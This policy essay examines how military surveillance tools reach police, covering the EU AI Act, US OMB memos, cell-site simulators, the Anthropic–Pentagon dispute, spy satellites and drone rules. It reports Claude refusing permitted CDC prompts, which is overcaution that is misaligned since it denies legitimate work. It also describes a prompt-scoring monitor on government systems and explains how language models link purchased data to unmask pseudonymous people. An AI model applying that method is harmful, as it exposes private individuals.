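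The Court also confined the national security exception to activities that governments carry out entirely themselves. The AI Act's exclusion also covers national security work by private companies, so it may conflict with the Court's case law. Until somebody brings a case, national authorities will decide what counts as national security, and according to Verfassungsblog, some governments will probably stretch the term to cover borders. Data protection law still applies where the personal data came from a company or a police force. The European Convention on Human Rights has no national security exclusion.

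To use the exclusion, a company would have to keep a separate version of its product for security agencies, and doing so may not be profitable. Most suppliers would rather sell the same software to everyone, and the Act covers products sold that way.

### The dates moved in 2026

The Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. National Law Review confirms that the delay includes law enforcement uses.

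| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most of the Act's bans, including limits on live face recognition by police in public places |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses on the Annex III list, including police and border uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already had in service |
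| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for AI in the EU's large migration and police databases, if in service before 2 August 2027 |

The last date comes from the consolidated text in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The amendment didn't postpone the registration article, but the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply yet, so the article probably has little effect before December 2027.

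A police force that starts using a former military system in November 2027 could run it unchanged for two years and nine months before the high-risk duties applied. A force that buys later might benefit too, because the grace period covers every unit of a model once its maker has lawfully put one on the market or into service, as long as the design stays the same. It isn't clear whether a first sale to an army counts. If it does, police could buy the same model in 2029 and not have to meet the duties until August 2030.

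The text of the Act therefore does cover a transferred system, but the critics are right about the effect for now. In December 2026 a European reviewer has to rely on the Act's bans, data protection law and human rights law. The law on police data processing already requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing, and Article 27 of the Act allows agencies to reuse parts of that assessment later.

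### White House rules for federal agencies

Two April 2025 memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) govern how US federal agencies use AI (M-25-21) and buy it (M-25-22). According to National Law Review, a use is *high-impact* if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on someone's rights, liberty, privacy or safety. For such uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, keep it under human oversight and offer a way to appeal.

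AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025) also requires an agency to stop using high-impact AI if it can't reduce the risks properly. The rule is strong on paper and makes no exception for products already used in war. But the memo is weaker than the Biden administration's version, which it replaced. Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025) lists what OMB dropped, including duties to assess fairness, reduce algorithmic discrimination, notify people harmed by AI-enabled decisions, and let people opt out. Without notice, a person wrongly selected by software may never learn that there was a decision to appeal.

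The memo's scope has three limits that matter for transfers. It binds only federal agencies, so a sheriff who buys the same software has no duties under it. It covers a product's AI functions rather than the whole information system, which may explain why Homeland Security's inventory entry for ELITE described tools for extracting addresses but left out the map. It also exempts AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence work, commanding troops, and weapons.

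As in Europe, that exclusion depends on how the system is used. If an immigration agency takes over an army's tracking software and runs it on an ordinary network to choose whom to arrest, the memo should apply. It may not apply if the army keeps the system and passes on only its alerts, as soldiers can do at the border. The AI would then still be part of a national security system, and the agency acting on the alerts could say that it operates no AI. The memo does not clearly settle this, so the agency should test the alerts as if the system were its own.

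M-25-21 also encourages agencies to record a purchased system's known limits and the origin of its data, and to test it in real-world conditions. These records are the ones most likely to be missing after a transfer, but the memo recommends them only "where practicable". Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* lists tracking performance and managing risk among the aims of the purchasing memo. Such records are much easier to get before signing the contract than afterwards.

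### Waivers and reclassification

An agency's own chief AI officer may also waive one or more of the requirements, according to the legal summary *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. No outside body has to agree, but the agency must publish the waiver, track it centrally and report it to OMB. Hunton notes that the agency must also publish its justification. The National Archives has promised to grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", but that policy doesn't bind a police agency.

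When an agency decides that a use isn't high-impact, it can lift more requirements than a waiver would, because none of the minimum practices then apply. The agency also no longer has to report the use individually, as OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires for high-impact uses. A reviewer who finds no waiver for a system should therefore check how the agency classified it and whether that classification ever changed.

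Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the practices or end the use. FedScoop's *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* reports that NASA and the State and Labor departments were among those that met the deadline. Others reclassified uses or still had work to do, and a few seemed to have missed it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* names Homeland Security and Justice, which employ most federal police and immigration officers, among the departments that were late in posting updated inventories. Homeland Security's weakened privacy review of Mobile Fortify and its missing assessment for ELITE are separate failures under older privacy rules, but they make it harder to excuse the delay as a paperwork problem.

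### How cell-site simulators reached the police

Secrecy can make a legally required review ineffective. US police used cell-site simulators for years before most judges knew what the devices did.

Nearby phones connect to a simulator as they would to a phone tower and send it their identity numbers. Police who know the identity number of a suspect's phone can drive around and use the strength and direction of its signal to find it, sometimes down to a single flat. If they don't know the number, they can collect every number in range at several places where they have seen the suspect, then look for the one that appears each time. Both methods can interrupt service for bystanders, whose phones connect too.

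The best-known cell-site simulator, the StingRay, came from the Harris Corporation, a Florida defence contractor that also supplied the armed forces and intelligence agencies. But the technology's origin is partly civilian. The FBI used an earlier device called Triggerfish in its hunt for the hacker Kevin Mitnick in 1995, and the German company Rohde & Schwarz was selling a similar product to authorities by 1996. In 2016 a congressional committee counted 434 simulators at the Justice and Homeland Security departments, which had spent about $95 million on the technology in five years.

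Cell-site simulators transmit on phone companies' frequencies, so Harris needed approval from the Federal Communications Commission to sell them to local police. The commission gave it on the condition that police coordinate with the FBI before acquiring or using one, and the FBI required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. A civil regulator had therefore reviewed the device, but only as a radio transmitter, and the condition on its approval became a means of keeping the device from the courts.

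The sheriff's office in Erie County, New York, signed such an agreement in 2012, and the New York Civil Liberties Union won the agreement's release in court three years later. The agreement barred the office from disclosing information about the device in court without the FBI's written consent. It also let the FBI ask the office to seek dismissal of a case rather than reveal that information. The released records also showed that the office had used its simulator 47 times in about four years and had obtained a court order only once.

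### What judges and defendants weren't told

When police did go to a judge, they often asked for a *pen register* order. Congress created these orders for devices that record the numbers a phone dials, and to get one, police need only certify that the information is relevant to an investigation. Their applications commonly left out that the simulator would search for a phone inside people's homes or collect data from bystanders. In 2009 emails, Florida police agreed to credit a "confidential source" for a location that a simulator had found. A judge reading such a file would have had no reason to ask about the technology.

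When defence lawyers found out that police had used a cell-site simulator, some prosecutors withdrew evidence or dropped whole cases. In Tallahassee, a judge ordered police to show a simulator to lawyers for Tadrae McKenzie, who was accused of an armed robbery with a BB gun. Prosecutors instead offered him six months' probation, although he had faced years in prison. In St. Louis, prosecutors dropped more than a dozen charges against three people in 2015, shortly before an officer was due to answer questions about a simulator. The prosecutors denied that the device was the reason.

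In 2014, a Baltimore detective refused to explain how police had found a robbery suspect's phone, citing a non-disclosure agreement. "You don't have a nondisclosure agreement with the court," Judge Barry Williams replied, and threatened to hold him in contempt. Prosecutors withdrew the phone and a gun from evidence. The following year, another detective testified that the city's police had used cell-site simulators about 4,300 times since 2007.

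The FBI argued that criminals would learn to avoid the devices if police described them in open court. That worry is reasonable, but a judge can examine technical details in private. The FBI also said in 2015 that the agreements didn't stop officers from telling a judge they had used a device. That is hard to reconcile with the text of the Erie County agreement, and police in Baltimore clearly understood theirs differently.

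### The warrant rules and the 2023 audit

The Justice Department changed its policy in September 2015, and Homeland Security followed the next month. Federal agents now generally need a warrant based on probable cause, must tell the judge how the simulator works and whom it might affect, and may not use it to collect the content of calls or messages. When looking for a known phone, they must delete the data as soon as they find the phone, and at least once a day. When trying to identify an unknown phone, they have up to 30 days to delete the data. The Justice Department's policy also applies when its agents help local police, but not when local police use their own simulators, and it gives defendants no enforceable rights.

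States partly filled that gap. Washington, California, Virginia, Utah, Minnesota and Illinois are among those that require a warrant, except in situations such as emergencies. Washington's 2015 law requires police to tell the judge about the area the device will cover and the bystanders it may affect. California lets a defendant ask a court to exclude evidence that police obtained by breaking the law, which gives police a reason to follow it. A Maryland appeals court also held, in *State v. Andrews* (2016), that using a simulator to find someone's phone is a search that requires a warrant. It criticised the non-disclosure agreement for keeping judges from assessing the method. The US Supreme Court has not ruled on the devices.

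In February 2023, Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the Secret Service and ICE's criminal investigators had not always obtained the court orders they needed to use cell-site simulators, including in some cases where they were helping other police agencies. Even in an emergency, when agents may switch on a simulator at once, they must apply for an order within 48 hours. ICE had also used simulators without the approved privacy impact assessment that the law requires.

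The published report blacked out how often the agencies had used simulators with and without warrants, so the public can't tell whether the auditors found a few lapses or a routine practice. No comparable public audit seems to have followed, even though ICE now makes far more arrests. In 2025 Forbes reported that ICE had obtained a warrant to use a simulator across about 30 blocks of Orem, Utah, to find a Venezuelan man under a deportation order. It is encouraging that agents sought a warrant, but one case can't show how often they use simulators without one. ICE could publish yearly totals of simulator uses, warrants and late emergency applications without revealing anything about how the device works that would help criminals.

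## Limits set by suppliers when one AI model serves soldiers and police

A *general-purpose model*, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many tasks without anyone rebuilding it, so an army and a police force can use the same model for different work. Moving it from one to the other may take only a new account, a new prompt or a connection to another database. This may leave auditors with fewer records than they would have for a cell-site simulator, which someone has to buy and drive to the right street, leaving an invoice and perhaps a log.

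### A transfer with nothing to ship

Suppose army analysts have written a prompt that has a model read field reports and list people who may be helping an insurgent group. An immigration agency already pays for the same model to translate documents. An official there copies the prompt, replaces "insurgent group" with "smuggling network" and connects the model to licence-plate records. This requires no new purchase or grant, so the people who approve those will not hear of it.

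A prompt copied from military use can carry over military design assumptions. If it instructs the model to include doubtful cases because a missed attacker could kill someone, the agency will get a long list of people who have probably done nothing. An alert threshold set for an outpost causes the same problem, but the assumption in a prompt is written in plain English, so a reviewer who asks for the prompt can read it. An agency should require a new review whenever staff connect a model to more personal data or use its output for a new kind of decision, even if they haven't bought anything.

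Anthropic's model Claude spread quickly through the US government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the dates. Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, announced that civilian agencies, Congress and the courts could also use Claude Gov.

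In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Its safeguards were meant for the general public and presumably didn't suit disease specialists, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix this. Police using a version built for intelligence officers could have the opposite problem, because the model might carry out requests that it would refuse from a member of the public.

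*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) warned about the use of commercial models in military surveillance and targeting. These models learn from personal data that companies copied from the internet or bought from brokers, so they link civilians' data to target lists. The paper suggests keeping both military systems and personal data separate from commercial models. That would break the link, but the Pentagon has since moved in the opposite direction. Even if a model were trained without personal data, an agency could still connect it to a database of such data, which is the more likely problem in policing.

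### What a model adds to purchased data

Older software such as Palantir's usually links records by a shared name, phone number or other identifier. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains that a language model can link records without a shared identifier by comparing what people wrote and how they wrote it. In recent studies, models matched pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in published interviews from which researchers had removed identifying details. Models can also work directly from reports, posts and transcripts that analysts once had to sort into categories.

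A file of posts might include an anonymous account whose owner complains about night shifts, mentions a broken lift at a particular hospital and plans to join a protest on Saturday. A second file, of phone locations, might show a few dozen phones that arrive at that hospital every evening and leave at dawn. Each further post about a bus route or a child's school would shorten the list of phones that could be the owner's. A patient detective could identify one person this way, but a model can do it for every account in the first file.

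An analyst can also start with a trait and ask who seems to have it. Just Security's examples are people likely to join a protest against ICE or to organise an anti-abortion rally. During the Vietnam War, the Army used some 1,500 agents to keep files on at least 100,000 Americans, including civil rights and anti-war activists, and needing that many agents limited the programme.

Most people on such a list would probably be there by mistake, because so few of those checked plan to join any given protest. The camera used to find a few wanted people at a railway station has the same problem. Just Security cites a study in which five models overestimated their chance of being right by 20% to 60%, though newer models may well overestimate it less. Greater accuracy wouldn't make this use acceptable, since going to a protest is legal and a correct list is more useful to an official who wants to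 punish protesters.

Much of the data for such searches is for sale. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), the Supreme Court extended *Carpenter*'s warrant rule for phone location records to even short periods of location history. Federal agencies maintain that the rule applies to records they force a company to disclose, but not to records they buy. An agency may therefore need a warrant to make a company disclose one suspect's location history for an afternoon, but not to buy months of location data on thousands of weather app users.

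The military is among the buyers of commercial data. According to Just Security, US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from consumer apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Several branches of the armed forces have reportedly paid for a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), Jason Koebler of 404 Media calls the use of surveillance contractors "a way to sidestep warrant requirements".

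Unlike advertisers, the agencies can arrest people or put them on a watchlist, which weakens any defense that they only buy what any advertiser can buy. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to ban purchases of certain data that would otherwise require a warrant, but the Senate never took it up. Under a framework for intelligence agencies from the same year, "sensitive" purchased data is supposed to get extra protection, but each agency decides which of its datasets are sensitive.

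### The two uses Anthropic kept off limits

With Congress stuck, Anthropic tried to limit the Pentagon's use of its AI through *usage restrictions*, contract terms in which a supplier forbids certain uses of its product. Its terms for the Pentagon were already looser than its public ones, and by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

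In autumn 2025, while discussing a new Pentagon platform, officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into all its contracts for AI services. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree.

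Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a *supply chain risk* if Amodei refused. That label lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products could endanger its systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to see how one company could be both a danger to national security and essential to it, as a judge later pointed out.

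Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei about a new contract and told him "we are very close here".

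Homeland Security was among the agencies that obeyed the president, and its leaders told staff to block all the department's users from Anthropic's tools. A dispute over a military contract therefore determined which AI model immigration officials could use, even though nobody had reviewed what they were using it for.

### Who should decide what is off limits

The Pentagon argued that the ban on surveillance was unnecessary. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, according to the radio station WFMD. On this view, the contract term would add a restriction only where the government had won a dispute over what the law allows, and a private company would then be interpreting a limit that courts and Congress had already set.

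*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes the broader objection. It argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but the armed forces can't plan around a crucial supplier that keeps control over lawful operations. Michael also said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. If they meant that literally, he was right to object, since no commander could wait for a company to answer the phone. Voters can also remove a president but have no say over a company's executives.

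Anthropic argued that AI had changed surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Amodei pointed out that the government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations, and that a model can assemble them into a profile of anybody. The company also thought that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

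Anthropic had the better argument on surveillance, because the Pentagon's assurance depends on how it defines mass domestic surveillance. Just Security reports that the department doesn't include its bulk purchases of Americans' data in that definition. Parnell's statement could therefore be sincere even if analysts ran a model on the location histories of millions of people.

But a supplier's ban has the same weakness if it leaves "mass surveillance" undefined. Just Security concludes that neither the companies' reassurances nor the current rules deal with the risk. A reviewer can at least replace the phrase in the contract with a rule an auditor could check, such as a ban on connecting the model to purchased location or browsing data without a warrant for a named person.

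### The agreements of May 2026

In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The stated purpose was "lawful operational use", very close to the wording Anthropic had refused.

OpenAI says its deal with the Pentagon bans mass domestic surveillance. The full agreements don't appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the ban covers purchased data or what OpenAI could do about a breach. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's earlier Pentagon deal as "safety theater". He may be right, but he wrote the memo within hours of losing the Pentagon as a customer to OpenAI.

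### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the appeals ruling in detail.

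| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
| Does bad intent matter? | Yes; the law is aimed at covert acts, not open disagreement over terms | No |
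| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Unconstitutional | Harmless, since Anthropic later got a chance to respond |
| Result | Designation set aside and the government-wide ban blocked | Designation upheld |

The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both courts may be right about what counts as a risk. They disagree about the government's motive. Lin's explanation, that the government meant to punish Anthropic, fits the wider ban better, because the government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with the company. The appeals court considered only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which a refusal to accept terms could explain without any wish to punish.

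The majority's reading of the word "manipulate" is the most important part of the decision for other suppliers. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the judges took it to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, for good or bad reasons. Under that reading, a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also took seriously what it called the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

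Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In the statute, "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she thought it must mean something similarly deceptive. Otherwise, she warned, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, fears that ordinary licence terms now expose a supplier to exclusion.

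This could affect policing because the 2018 act gives the same power to the heads of other executive agencies. If a supplier refused to let its model choose people for deportation, Homeland Security could in theory call that a supply chain risk, though it would have to argue that national security was at stake.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the court will probably agree, since it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the petition had appeared by early December.

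Until the full court acts, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal that ruling. When the courts first split in April, MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, noted that defence contractors couldn't use Claude in Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere. An immigration agency may therefore be free to use a model that the Pentagon has excluded as a security risk. This difference gives a reviewer almost no evidence of whether the model is suitable, because the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

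### What a supplier can see and stop

Anthropic's safeguards on its commercial service can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, so the company might notice if a police department with an ordinary account broke the usage policy. On Pentagon systems, Anthropic can't see the prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the company can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic also can't alter a model or shut it down after delivery. Lin described the usage policy on these systems as "a purely contractual limit".

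In a declaration for the Pentagon on 17 March, Michael first claimed that Anthropic might well alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. His next declaration, a week later, covered only the risk from new versions. This narrower argument has some force, because the Pentagon will want better models and Anthropic trains them. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each version before use, which should catch crude sabotage but might miss a refusal that occurs only in rare situations.

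Anthropic could enforce its contract by training the next version of its model to refuse the forbidden uses, or by not supplying a next version. The September ruling allows the government to treat such control as a security risk. On a classified network, a supplier therefore has little power to enforce its limits, and the government can use that power as grounds for excluding it.

To enforce a contract, a supplier must also find out when it has been broken, and on a classified network it will usually depend on someone else to report this. Media reports said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company didn't object. Michael still cited Anthropic's questions about a military operation as a reason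 to distrust it, so other suppliers may decide it is safer not to ask such questions.

An independent official could do this job better. The risk scores already exist, so an inspector general with the right clearance could compare the highest ones with the contract. A police agency can do something similar by recording prompts and data connections and naming someone outside the unit to read the record. Without such review, a usage restriction, like the warnings in ELITE's user guide, works only if officers follow it.

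### When the buyer can switch supplier

At the February meeting, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" but said he had many other vendors, none of whom had ever raised such concerns. Even if Anthropic wins everything it has asked for in court, its restrictions won't bind the Pentagon's other suppliers. Lin's orders leave the department free to use a different model, and Anthropic never claimed a right to the contract.

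Switching suppliers takes time. The Pentagon gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which suggests that a supplier with a clearly better model has some leverage until competitors catch up. But with eight other companies under contract, one supplier's refusal will probably lead an analyst to run a search with a different model rather than abandon it.

The refusal's one lasting benefit was that it made a contract term public and started an argument about what counts as surveillance, which the May agreements alone might not have done. But Anthropic estimated that, if the full set of measures took effect, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which had no part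 in the dispute. Few companies that sell to police could survive losses on that scale, and their shareholders would probably not let them take the risk.

A city or agency that wants a supplier's limit to last should write it into its own purchasing rules, so that it applies to whichever company wins the next contract.

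## Setting conditions before a transfer: approvals and funding bans

A purchasing rule takes effect before police have the system, when a transfer is easiest to stop because no investigation depends on the system yet. National governments can also act this early by requiring a senior official to approve each use or by withholding funding. The United States has tried such controls with spy satellites, military drones and data-mining software.

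### Spy satellites and the office that never opened

American spy satellites have photographed the United States since the 1960s. Their orbits cross the country, and engineers tested the cameras on domestic sites of known size. Civil agencies soon asked for the pictures, mainly for mapping and disaster relief. A few reported uses were closer to policing. Richelson (2007), in *U.S. Reconnaissance Satellites*, mentions images of civil disturbances in Detroit in the 1960s, of boat traffic in the Florida Keys, and of the cabin of Ted Kaczynski, the serial bomber known as the "Unabomber".

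From 1975, civil agencies sent their requests for secret satellite images through the Civil Applications Committee, chaired by the director of the US Geological Survey. A presidential commission had just found that some of the CIA's aerial photography might be helping law enforcement, which was outside the agency's proper role. The Congressional Research Service's *Satellite Surveillance* lists the Agriculture Department and NASA among the committee's members in 2001, but not the Justice Department. John Deutch, who then led the intelligence agencies, said in 1996 that they helped only on request and needed permission to photograph US territory. The civil agency usually received an unclassified map or diagram instead of the secret image.

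In 2005 a study group led by Keith Hall, a former head of the agency that builds US intelligence satellites, examined why police barely used them. It found that intelligence agencies avoided working with police because a trial could force them to reveal how they had obtained an image. The same conflict later led prosecutors to drop cases that relied on cell-site simulators. Hall's group proposed a new office in the Department of Homeland Security to handle requests from police and others. In May 2007 the Director of National Intelligence gave the department this job, and the department planned to open the National Applications Office that October.

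The House committee that oversees the department learned of the plan from the press in August. Its chairman, Bennie Thompson, complained of "no briefing, no hearing, no phone calls". The administration said that the intelligence and appropriations committees had approved the money. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the approval may have been in a classified annex that Thompson's committee never saw.

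### What Congress required, and what its auditors found

In December 2007 Congress barred the use of money from the annual spending act to start the office until the Homeland Security Secretary certified that the office complied with all existing laws, including privacy and civil liberties standards. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also had to review the certification. Congress renewed these conditions in September 2008.

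The Secretary of Homeland Security certified the National Applications Office on 9 April 2008. That November, GAO's *National Applications Office Certification Review* (2008) concluded that the department hadn't fully justified the certification. The largest gap concerned law enforcement requests, which the office's charter barred until the agencies involved had settled the legal questions. The Secretary had therefore certified the office before anyone knew whether its most disputed work would be lawful.

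Those questions were difficult. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court let regulators photograph a factory from a plane but suggested that satellite surveillance might need a warrant. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), it held that police use of a thermal camera to measure the heat coming from a home is a search. Intelligence satellites can support radar and infrared analysis as well as ordinary photography. GAO also wanted the department to define the difference between law enforcement and homeland security requests. Without a clear definition, staff might accept a police request under the wrong heading.

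GAO's warning about annual memoranda is useful for any approval scheme. Each year, an agency would submit a memorandum outlining the requests it planned to make, and staff would then review each request. GAO warned that if the memorandum was too broad, staff might accept requests they should reject. For example, a memorandum about "border security in south Texas" could seem to justify a picture of almost any ranch there.

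The funding condition had two weaknesses. It required GAO to review the certification but not to approve it, so from November 2008 the department could have argued that it had met the terms. The 2007 version restricted only money in the same act, while the office's first funds had probably come from the intelligence budget, which Congress passes with defence spending. There is no sign that the department tried to exploit either weakness.

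### Whether police wanted the pictures

Janet Napolitano, the new Homeland Security Secretary, cancelled the office on 23 June 2009. The Los Angeles Times' *Homeland Security kills spy satellite program* reports that she had consulted state and local police and learned that they had more pressing priorities. William Bratton, the Los Angeles police chief, wrote to her on behalf of 56 major police departments that the office was "not an issue of urgency". He added that, as far as he knew, major police organisations had not had a chance to take part in the plan before. One of his deputies, Michael Downing, said that using the satellites would have been extremely complicated and full of privacy problems.

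Lack of demand probably explains the cancellation better than the funding condition does, especially as the 2005 study had already found that police hardly used satellites. But the condition helps explain why Napolitano had only a plan to cancel, and not an office with staff and regular customers, which would have been harder to shut. The department postponed the opening in September 2007 while it answered the committee's questions, and the condition then helped keep the office closed for 18 months, until someone asked its intended users whether they wanted it.

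Cancelling the office before it opened didn't end all domestic use of the satellites. A Homeland Security official told the Los Angeles Times that the satellites would still help with natural disasters and with security planning for events such as the Super Bowl. In 2011 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the arrangements in place at the time weren't public. Outsiders therefore don't know how often police have since received satellite pictures by another route.

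### The Defense Secretary's approval of drone flights

In September 2006 the Pentagon forbade its units to fly drones for civil agencies without approval from the Secretary of Defense or someone the Secretary had designated. The best evidence on how the rule worked is the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Use of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2015). Inspectors asked the armed services and the National Guard for every case since the rule began, including refusals. They then interviewed the officials who had handled the requests and visited a selection of units.

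The inspectors received fewer than 20 cases from 2006 to 2015, including some requests that were refused. They found no violation of law or policy, and no Secretary had ever delegated the approval. This is a good record, but the services themselves supplied the list. The approval process also left few formal records, and the Secretary's office had handled some requests by telephone. If a unit had flown without permission and not reported it, the inspectors might well have missed it.

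The rule also discouraged units from making requests. One Air Force unit wanted to fly Predators or Reapers for the Department of Energy throughout a wildfire season, which would also have trained its crews, but gave up when it learned that it needed the Secretary's approval. When a mayor visiting a Marine base asked for a drone to look for potholes, the Marines denied the request, Military Times reported. According to the inspectors, local commanders had decided that it wasn't worth taking to the Secretary. Refusing the pothole request did little harm, but the wildfire flights might have been useful.

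Commanders told the inspectors that they wanted more domestic flying because the wars overseas were winding down and crews needed realistic practice. Some were also unsure when they needed the Secretary's approval. One unit flew in a Department of Energy exercise without it after the Joint Staff decided that approval was unnecessary in military airspace.

### The present rule

The inspectors found no federal statute specifically on such flights, so the rule was Pentagon policy, which a Defense Secretary could change by memo, as James Mattis did in August 2018. The Department of Defense's *Guidance for the Domestic Use of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018) lets regional military commanders approve using drones under 1,320 pounds to assess disasters and other incidents. Governors may approve their own National Guard's use of such drones for the same purpose and for search and rescue.

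The Secretary must still approve any drone support for civilian police and any joint training with them, whatever the size of the drone, and can't delegate the decision. Requests should arrive at least 30 days ahead, though the Secretary can give approval by telephone for urgent flights to protect life or property. For flights that governors approve, the memo says that using a drone to monitor protesters "would not be an appropriate use".

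The memo has a separate rule for counter-drug operations, which lets a regional commander approve drone support if the Secretary has delegated that power. A reviewer should check how the military classified any flight near the border, where the same patrol may be looking for both drugs and people.

The Federation of American Scientists noted in 2021 that the 2018 memo was still in effect. The Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025) concerns buying drones, and no public replacement for the domestic rule seems to have appeared by early December 2026. It is harder to tell whether units follow the rule, because the inspectors' count ends in 2015 and covers only support for civil agencies, while most domestic flights are for training. The 2018 memo requires yearly reports on the missions flown, the sensors used and the agencies helped, and a reviewer should ask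 for them.

### Border-agency Predators

The Pentagon's rule covers drones that it paid for, or that its personnel, its contractors or the National Guard fly. CBP, the border agency, has operated its own MQ-9 Reapers, which it calls Predator Bs, since 2005, according to FLYING's *CBP Deploys Predator Drones, Black Hawks to Surveil Downtown LA*. It has around eight, all unarmed, and keeps some on an Army base in Arizona. CBP does not need the Secretary of Defense's approval when its own crews fly them.

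CBP also flies its drones for other agencies. In 2011 a North Dakota sheriff used one to watch a farm where armed men had driven officers away in a dispute over six cows. The drone showed that the three men police were looking for were unarmed, and officers arrested them. Using the drone was probably safer for everybody, but the approval rule for military drones played no part in it.

404 Media's *CBP Flew Drones to Help ICE 50 Times in Last Year* is based on flight logs from March 2024 to March 2025, which list at least 50 flights for ICE. CBP also flew for the FBI, and Jennifer Lynch of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said it had never stopped flying for state and local agencies. The military's list has fewer entries, even though it covers more than eight years. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because one military case could include several flights and CBP's logs may cover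 smaller drones as well as Predators. They still suggest that a great deal of this flying happens outside the Pentagon's rule.

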